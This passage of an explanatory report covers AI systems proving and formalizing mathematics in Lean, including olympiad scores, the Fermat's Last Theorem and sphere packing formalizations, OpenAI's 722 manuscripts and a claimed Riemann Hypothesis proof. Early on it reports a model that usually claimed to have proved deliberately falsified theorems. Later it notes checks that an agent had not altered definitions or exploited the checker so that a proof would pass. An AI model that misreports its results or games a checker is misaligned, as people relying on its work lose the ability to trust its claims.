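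The kernel makes it safe to use a planner that is often wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test called BrokenArXiv, in which MathArena asked models to prove claims from recent research papers that it had altered to make them false. Models earned credit for objecting or admitting that they couldn't produce a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model LEAP uses, scored only 16 per cent because it usually claimed to have proved the false statement. GPT-5.5 scored 72 per cent.

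Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro criticize and revise its answer raised its score on one month's set of false statements from 14 to 35 per cent, which was still low. It often tried to repair a flawed proof when it should have rejected the statement. A model working inside LEAP can make the same mistake, but Lean won't accept the resulting proof, so the mistake only wastes computing time.

Formal success now depends heavily on informal ability, because a prover like LEAP can't write a good plan for a problem that its language model can't reason about informally. If a new model is better at mathematics in English, developers can connect it to Lean and get a better formal prover without training a separate one. Formal systems could then improve almost as soon as informal ones, which would keep the lag short.

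The evidence for this dependence is still incomplete because Kung and colleagues didn't measure how much the English plans contribute. They tested LEAP without shared lemmas and without the reviewer, but not without the plans. A good plan isn't enough by itself, since correct English proofs did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro solve more of the olympiad-style problems in Lean.

The choice of model also matters for reasons other than planning skill. Numina-Lean-Agent normally uses Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for informal discussion. When Kung and colleagues ran it on Gemini alone, its score fell from 76.7 to 43.3 per cent on the Basic set and from 43.3 to 23.3 per cent on the Advanced set. LEAP did much better with the same Gemini model, so a system's design can matter as much as the model it uses. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Numina-Lean-Agent, since its developers had set it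 up for a different combination of models.

### The 2026 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July 2026. Two Chinese companies soon announced perfect scores of 42 out of 42. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the RedNote result on 22 July. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores.

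#### Who graded the solutions

According to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the olympiad's organizers had graded the solutions. Both results were probably proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which is what the organizers normally mark, though the article doesn't specify the format.

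The evidence that the AI systems were officially graded comes mainly from the companies. AFP took the students' results from the olympiad's scoreboard but attributed the AI scores to Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and it quoted no confirmation from the organizers. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reports that both systems went through the official grading process, but the article gives the wrong year for AlphaProof's silver-level result, so it isn't strong confirmation. In 2025, by contrast, the olympiad's president publicly commented on the quality of Google's solutions.

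Official grading procedures can also vary. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that at the 2025 closing party, AI company representatives walked around with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Student marks, by contrast, depend on confidential marking schemes and discussions among coordinators and team leaders. The coordinator also wrote that there were no formal rules for AI participation that year. The 2026 conditions AFP describes seem stricter, at least about when companies received the problems and how long they had to solve them.

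#### An investor's test

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi K3). Das reported that all four scored 42. According to Jurnalul, the grading was done by AI agents based on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, the developer of one of the systems tested. The olympiad's organizers did not grade the solutions.

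MathArena's work on the 2026 United States olympiad gives a rough idea of how far to trust such a grader. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded alone, it gave its own solutions an average of 58.9 per cent, while the final human-reviewed mark was 47.0. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions 80.4 per cent instead of 74.4, but overmarked GPT-5.4's nearly perfect solutions by only 0.6 points. The grader in Das's test may therefore have missed some errors, but it probably wouldn't have given a perfect score to a very weak set of solutions.

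Neither AFP nor Jurnalul reports how long Axiom's system took or whether it wrote its solutions in Lean, as Axiom's Putnam solutions were. If it did, the score requires less trust in the grader, because someone would only have to check that the Lean statements matched the olympiad problems. Formal and informal systems would also have reached perfect scores within about the same week, making the lag too short to measure reliably.

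### Contest problems and research problems

For proofs in Lean, a perfect contest score is a poor guide to performance on newer mathematics, although Das wrote that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". MathArena tested provers on newer work with ArXivLean, a set of 41 theorems from research papers of March and April 2026. GPT-5.4 translated the theorems into Lean, and human experts checked the translations. The team kept only theorems that Mathlib could express without many new definitions.

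Models could use tools up to 200 times per problem to run Lean, search its libraries and save lemmas they had proved. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved 17 per cent of the theorems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 15 per cent. Yet when answering in English, GPT-5.5 had scored 98 per cent on the United States olympiad, and it answered 74 per cent of MathArena's research questions correctly.

Those research questions were different problems and required only a final answer, so the scores of 74 and 17 per cent are not directly comparable. A single ArXivLean problem may also need thousands of lines of code. GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per attempt, while some agentic provers cost more than $50 per problem. Systems like LEAP have since proved some open research problems. A larger budget might therefore raise the scores considerably.

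## September 2025 to September 2026: Translating long published proofs into Lean

An AI system that proves a contest problem in Lean has to find the argument itself. When a published proof exists, the system has to translate it and fill in the missing steps. Between September 2025 and September 2026, AI systems did this for several famous theorems. The largest was Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of Claude agents formalized in 11 days, three years before a human project with a more limited aim was scheduled to end.

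### How long people took

Thomas Hales settled the Kepler conjecture in 1998. He and his collaborators completed the machine-checked version on 10 August 2014, after about 20 work-years. According to their official account, *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), major work on the written part of the proof began in 2008 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. A conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned the project into a large international collaboration, and five doctoral theses contributed to it.

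Lean projects with many volunteers have been faster. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem for Fields medalist Peter Scholze, took roughly 18 months, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem seemed likely to take much longer. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, with help from Richard Taylor, and the proof relies on decades of earlier work in number theory. Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a modern version of it. His grant, about £1 million over five years, runs until September 2029. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Taylor planned nearly all of the route in discussions with Buzzard. But Buzzard promised his funder only to reduce the theorem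 to results known in the 1980s, leaving the formalization of those results for later.

### Gauss and the prime number theorem

Math, Inc., a San Francisco start-up, announced in September 2025 that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong form of the prime number theorem. The theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the strong form also bounds the error in that estimate. Lichtman and Han (2025) present the result in *Gauss* as the answer to a challenge that the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set in January 2024.

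The code has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. According to Math, Inc., Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs in a few weeks, while people supplied "targeted" scaffolding and reviewed key lemmas and strategies. The company doesn't quantify this help, so it is unclear how much of the planning Gauss did.

Lean users immediately saw the length of the code's proofs as a drawback. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) asked them on behalf of Math, Inc. how to make the technology useful to the community. One of the first replies, from Matthew Ballard, called the long proofs "monster proof bodies".

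### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of a space that identical balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best arrangement in eight dimensions, the E8 packing, fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 per cent. Her proof uses an earlier theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, in which any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function whose upper limit equals the density of E8, so no arrangement can be denser. Within days, she and four colleagues had solved the 24-dimensional case by similar means.

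Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the eight-dimensional proof with Viazovska in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Over the next two years, a small team and a growing group of volunteers defined sphere packings, densities and the E8 lattice in Lean and developed much of the required theory that Mathlib lacked.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck et al., 2026) gives examples of what the translation involved. Viazovska's function uses integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper, a standard theorem allows one path to replace another, but Mathlib had that theorem only for rectangles, so the team built the paths from horizontal and vertical segments. Another step needed a path that touches the real line, where the functions are undefined. A reader would accept this step because the functions shrink to zero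 as the path approaches the line, but the team had not yet proved it in Lean.

#### Five days for one case, two weeks for the other

Math, Inc. started contributing in November 2025. Gauss filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months, and then the company stopped communicating. According to *The Sphere Packing Project* on the Lean community blog, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh on 30 January 2026 and asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

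Gauss started from the human blueprint and about 20,000 lines of human-led Lean code, and completed the eight-dimensional proof in five days, including the step with the awkward path. The project grew to 80,000 lines before a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. The team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

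The 24-dimensional case took two weeks. Poiroux, who works at the company, told Scientific American that Gauss received only the published paper and turned it into around 120,000 lines of Lean. This is better evidence of what Gauss can do without a human plan, but it is imperfect because the two proofs share much of their mathematics and the eight-dimensional code already existed.

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad credits the first result to almost two years of human planning and scaffolding as well as to Gauss. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and directs an institute that promotes computer-aided mathematics.

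The eight-dimensional theorem is stated using the project's own definitions, and changing the definition of density could make it easy to prove. Before agreeing to a joint announcement, the maintainers therefore confirmed that Gauss had not changed any definitions. They also checked which axioms the proof used and looked for code that might make Lean accept an invalid proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

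Anthropic started its run early on 7 August 2026 and finished the last missing piece at 10 p.m. on 17 August. It announced the result on 4 September. The result contained no new mathematics, unlike that year's AI work on the Riemann Hypothesis. The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument rather than the modern route in Buzzard's project.

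The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 17. From these numbers, one can build the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. The curve has an associated Galois representation, which records how the symmetries of algebraic numbers rearrange certain points on the curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur's shows that this representation doesn't break into simpler parts.
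3. Wiles's argument, which begins with a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a particular kind, called weight 2 and level 2. No suitable form of that kind exists, so the numbers a, b and c can't exist either.

Smaller primes need a different proof. People had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, as Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

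Mathlib lacked most of the objects in steps 2 to 4, so the agents had to build them. Their final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a total of about 10.5 million lines excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

#### Why the first attempts stalled

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the first agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. About 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these failed attempts.

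Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the simple approach to dividing a large Lean project, letting every agent edit the same files and replace `sorry`s, doesn't scale. Whenever a file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents editing neighbouring parts of a file interfere with one another.

The later run used Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia. Peng also works at Anthropic. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a theorem by citing other statements on the platform, even unproved ones. The citations form a graph, with the main theorem at the top and open statements at the bottom, and agents use the graph to choose what to work on next.

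Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and some chosen corner must have at least √n chosen neighbours. Huang's proof uses a matrix, a table of numbers with one row and one column for each corner. Neighbouring corners have an entry of 1 or −1, and all other entries are 0. The platform's proof sketch relies on four lemmas:

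- The entries of the matrix are as described.
- Half of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) are √n and the other half are −√n.
- If someone deletes fewer than half of the rows and the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the number of neighbours of the best-connected corner.

Together, these lemmas imply the theorem. As with LEAP's sketches, Lean can check that implication first, and four agents can then prove the lemmas at the same time. If one agent rewrites its proof, nobody has to recompile the other proofs, because they depend only on the lemma's statement.

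The graph also let the Fermat project finish suddenly. When the last open statement was proved, the platform marked everything above it in the graph as proved within seconds, including Ribet's theorem and the main theorem.

#### What people contributed

Anthropic reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean or mathematics during the run. Peng occasionally set priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. The agents adapted 106 files, with credit, from Buzzard's project and from the earlier work on smaller primes, and their opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project. Those files are a tiny part of the total, but people had already done the harder work of organizing the 1990s argument into a clear exposition.

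The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and checked one another's before trying to prove them. Without this check, an agent could spend days trying to prove something false. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma by arguing through a case, and another agent caught the mistake by calculating that case. The agents' time estimates were less reliable. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes.

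Gemini 3.1 Pro had not done better on olympiad-style problems when given correct proofs to copy, but the Fermat agents had a newer model and a budget of about six billion output tokens, and Lean checked every lemma. Anthropic hasn't published the cost, and Buzzard wondered whether it exceeded his £1 million.

A much smaller budget can be enough for an easier theorem. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

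#### Checking the result

Prove2Me checks each proof on the assumption that the statements it cites are true, so its "proved" mark on the main theorem did not rule out mistakes in the graph, such as two theorems that depend on each other. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, then built them as one Lean project. The build would have failed if the result depended on a `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

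It also derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file that relies only on Mathlib. Nobody has to read the 29,510 other statements to trust the result. A wrong definition of "modular form" by the agents could have made the proof fail, but it couldn't have changed what the final statement means.

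The team also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel. This was sensible because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that made an invalid short proof of the same theorem look valid. Buzzard compiled the 13.4 million lines and ran comparator himself, and the proof passed.

### Delays and lines per page

In the table, the formalization delay starts in the year each proof became public, and length is the page count of the main published papers.

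| Theorem | Informal proof | Machine-checked proof | Delay | Lines of formal proof | Pages | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years | 500,000 | 121 | 4,100 |
| Strong prime number theorem | 1899 | 2025 | 126 years | 25,000 | Not counted | – |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | 2016 | 2026 | 10 years | 60,000 | 25 | 2,400 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | 2016 | 2026 | 10 years | 120,000 | 17 | 7,100 |
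| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 2026 | 31 years | 13.4 million | 129 | 104,000 |

The Kepler page count comes from the page range of Hales's 2005 journal article, as listed in Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*. The full argument was longer and included a lot of computer code, so 4,100 lines per page is an overestimate. The project used HOL Light and Isabelle instead of Lean.

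Fermat's ratio is so high mainly because the 129 pages leave out the results Wiles cited from Mazur, Ribet and Langlands, and the agents had to prove the parts of those they needed. Buzzard estimates that the formalization covers "thousands of pages of the literature". If that means 3,000 pages, the ratio falls to about 4,500 lines per page, similar to the figures for Kepler and sphere packing.

Difficulty again explains little of the variation in delay, because the delay keeps growing while nobody is working on a formalization. The time from the start of serious work to the finish is a better measure of ability. Formalizing the text of the Kepler proof took six years. Eight-dimensional sphere packing took about two years, and Gauss completed the remainder in five days. The 24-dimensional case took two weeks, and Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. If these speeds carry over to new papers,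 the delay could shrink to days or weeks for any result that someone is willing to pay to check. Buzzard expects Lean versions of modern research to start appearing "on the fly".

Experts had studied the proofs of all these theorems for years, and clear expositions were available. A new paper may leave out steps that only its authors know how to fill in, so its proof could take longer to formalize than an older one of the same length.

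### Why the code is hard to reuse

Avigad called the formalization of Viazovska's theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted the theorem. The sphere packing team wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later projects.

Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss's code defined many small auxiliary objects without the supporting lemmas that would make them useful elsewhere. It also repeated patterns that a person would have turned into a shared lemma. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it.

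The Fermat code has similar problems on a larger scale. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with Buzzard's project, and Anthropic published the assessment. It gives several reasons why Mathlib could not accept the code as it stands:

- **Narrow theorems.** The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Langlands–Tunnell only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Mathlib wants the general versions.
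- **Duplication.** About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- **Fragility.** Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26 per cent of the proof files, and 19 per cent needed individual repairs.
- **No explanations.** Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping.

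These are Claude's own figures, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone recounted them. But the company had little reason to publish unflattering numbers if it thought they were wrong.

The duplication results partly from the method that made the project work. Separating statements from proofs let agents work without waiting for one another, but it also meant that an agent couldn't see a lemma it needed if that lemma was inside another proof. Chen and colleagues hope that Prove2Me's proved theorems will grow into a reusable library. Judging by the Fermat code, someone would first have to collect the useful lemmas and remove the copies.

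Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured this tendency in other AI-written mathematics, mostly 96 projects from OpenAI. The study estimates how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 per cent of the possible saving and Mathlib's achieve 73 per cent. Among proofs that don't use automated tactics, the gap is smaller, at 55 and 86 per cent, so automation explains only part of the difference.

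Buzzard still has work to do, because he promised his funder contributions to Mathlib and a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce either. He does think AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The Fermat proof partly supports this, because each layer relies on thousands of machine-written theorems below it, but those theorems will be harder to use for other purposes.

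### A false step in a published proof

Formalization can also show that a published argument is wrong, but the Fermat project found no such error. Buzzard had been 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, and he reports that the Lean version faithfully follows the early literature. People had already found the serious mistake, a gap that a reviewer's question exposed two months after Wiles presented his proof in 1993. Wiles took a year to repair it, eventually with Taylor's help.

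Axiom, the company whose prover solved all twelve Putnam problems, found counterexamples to an assertion that readers had accepted in another published proof, of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups and has a proof that fills thousands of journal pages. The theorem may still be true, because its proof might need only a weaker assertion or have another way around the faulty step. A reader can accept such a step because it sounds plausible or because earlier readers accepted it, but a formal proof can't include it until someone corrects it.

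## 2026: New research theorems, some released only as Lean code

Experts had accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem decades before Claude agents translated it into Lean. In 2026 AI systems also proved new theorems, for which there was no accepted proof to compare with the machine's. Some of these proofs first appeared in English, and a Lean version followed hours later, months later or not at all. Others appeared only as Lean code, and people then had to work out why the theorem was true.

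### Research proofs written in English first

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by specialists who already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the model's informal proofs and warns that they are hard to verify without expert review.

A computer check of a proof could arrive months after the proof itself. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. Number 1051 on the usual list, which he posed with Ronald Graham in 1980, concerns sums of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … for whole numbers that grow extremely fast, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. The conjecture is that such a sum is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case, and the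 company reported the result in December 2025. *LeanMarathon* (2026), published the following June, describes a system that turned the resulting paper into 8,513 lines of Lean without a `sorry`. The system also formalized a paper covering three more Erdős problems. Harmonic's Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours, even though the papers already laid out the arguments.

By August, the leading companies could produce informal and Lean proofs of a few results at nearly the same time. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That month Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann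 Hypothesis but had found a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while a third employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours to solve, 17 to formalize

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always behave well is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a forced version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The claimed result is that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points, as Scientific American explains.

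e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech report, says that about ten thousand cooperating agents worked on the problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, they took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The formalization delay was therefore less than a day, and both versions existed when OpenAI made its announcement.

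The Indian Express describes a preprint arguing that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, the Lean proof could still establish the theorem, provided the formal statement is correct. But the kernel's check would not cover the paper's reasoning, and anyone who wanted to learn from the paper would have to check it by hand.

The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related fluid equations, and they alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing the company for announcing its result before allowing time to write it up properly or cite earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

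Computational Complexity observed that the fluid researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Buckmaster also held one result back because Lean had not yet verified it. A month later, OpenAI did not wait for Lean verification in the same way.

### 722 manuscripts, 300 of them with Lean proofs

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published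 the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

According to OpenAI's repository, 300 (about 42 per cent) of the 719 main results that remained after the first withdrawals had Lean proofs. The other 419 had only manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about half.

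On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts it had released a day earlier (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. A reader can easily miss such a sign error, but Lean's kernel would reject a proof that contained it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

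Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but the true error rate could be much higher because few people have read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worried mainly about those without Lean proofs. If a specialist took one month to check each of the 419, checking them all would take 35 years of work. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages, which Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found overwhelming.

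OpenAI released many results without a Lean version, although it had formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. It gave no reason in the accounts by Infobae and Retraction Watch. Mathlib may lack the definitions that some of the results need, as it does for many graduate-level algebra problems. The company may also have preferred not to wait, since it promised to add formalizations later.

Readers disagreed about the quality of the writing. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Some of the English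 proofs apparently failed to show readers why the theorems were true.

The mathematics still impressed many people. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. e15 reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept after finding answers in the release to 16 problems he had worked on for years. But the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

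Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Google DeepMind had been more open about the failures of its formal system.

### Open problems solved in Lean

That system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses language models to write proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues call their work the first large-scale evaluation of how well this method solves open problems. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, whose contributors often record patterns they can't prove.

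It failed on the other 448, or 91 per cent, but no mathematician had to read the failed proofs, whereas mathematicians have to check OpenAI's manuscripts for mistakes. The manuscripts probably covered much harder problems, so the two releases don't show which company's system is better at mathematics.

Axiom has published several research results that AxiomProver, its Putnam system, proved in Lean. One paper, *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, is about square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. For example, 10 is square-free, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. A walk starts at a square-free number and adds digits on the right, one at a time, so that every number along the way is square-free. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever digit is added. In binary, 22 is a dead end, because adding a 0 gives 44, which is 4 × 11,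 and adding a 1 gives 45, which is 9 × 5.

The problem is to find a formula about these dead ends in any number base. According to *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), AxiomProver received the question in ordinary language, without the answer. It worked out a formula and returned it in a Lean statement, with a Lean proof that the formula is correct. The human authors then wrote the paper without AI.

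A Lean proof can be turned into an explanation people can follow, but this can take a lot of work. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver proved the central estimate from an English statement alone, but its Lean proofs did not look like the argument the paper eventually gave. To write that argument, the authors had to read through the code, reconstruct the ideas and leave out the routine details.

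Axiom chose at least some of its problems to suit the method. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) explains that the company expected the proof to avoid most of the theory that Mathlib lacks. In other cases Lean checked only part of the argument. *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) credits AxiomProver with the key reformulation and the proof strategy, but its appendix describes a Lean check of only one lemma, so readers have to judge the rest of the proof themselves.

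Five journals had accepted papers of this kind when Axios published *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said some of the proofs had taken the system about 24 hours. He wants each result to have both a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for Lean's kernel to check. That was practical for theorems whose Lean proofs a few authors could read and understand.

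### The Riemann Hypothesis, released as code

On 20 November Alpöge claimed in a four-page note on his website to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. There was no paper, and the proof was a 14-part archive of Lean code. The archive had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day after the release, the developers of Lean and the Mathlib community said they had full confidence in the proof.

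#### What the hypothesis says about primes

The zeta function begins as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of its zeros, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part ½. These zeros control how far the primes can stray from their average distribution. The proof uses a particular measure of the straying:

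> G(y) = the sum, over n up to y, of Λ(n) × (y/n − 1), minus y log y, plus (1 + γ)y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The sum measures the primes and their powers up to y, and the other terms subtract the expected amount. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11 and the expected amount is 7.25, so G is 1.86.

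If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is 1.84. At y = 10 the limit is 0.15, and the actual deviation is 0.02. If some zero had real part 0.7 instead, the deviations would eventually grow like y to the power 0.7 and exceed the limit. Proving that sums like G never get too large would therefore rule out such a zero.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three stages:

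1. **A ceiling.** The proof constructs combinations of sums like G that stay below x to a power only slightly larger than ½. The ceiling holds at every point x of certain long intervals, which can start as far out as one likes.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part greater than ½ would push the sums through the ceiling somewhere in those intervals, so there are no such zeros.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line with real part ½. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

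The last two stages are fairly standard. Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling.

#### Where the ceiling comes from

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by finding a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 20-fold zero at every point, there are at most five points.

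Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a 20-fold zero, but divisibility can play a similar role. If 2²⁰, 3²⁰ and 5²⁰ all divide a nonzero whole number, the number must be at least 30²⁰. So if a separate argument shows that the number is smaller, at least one of these powers doesn't divide it. In the same way, an upper limit on size gives an upper limit on a sum over primes. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* identifies this tension between high divisibility and limited size as one of the proof's central ideas.

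The proof gets its divisibility from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the same effect as one more repeated zero. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

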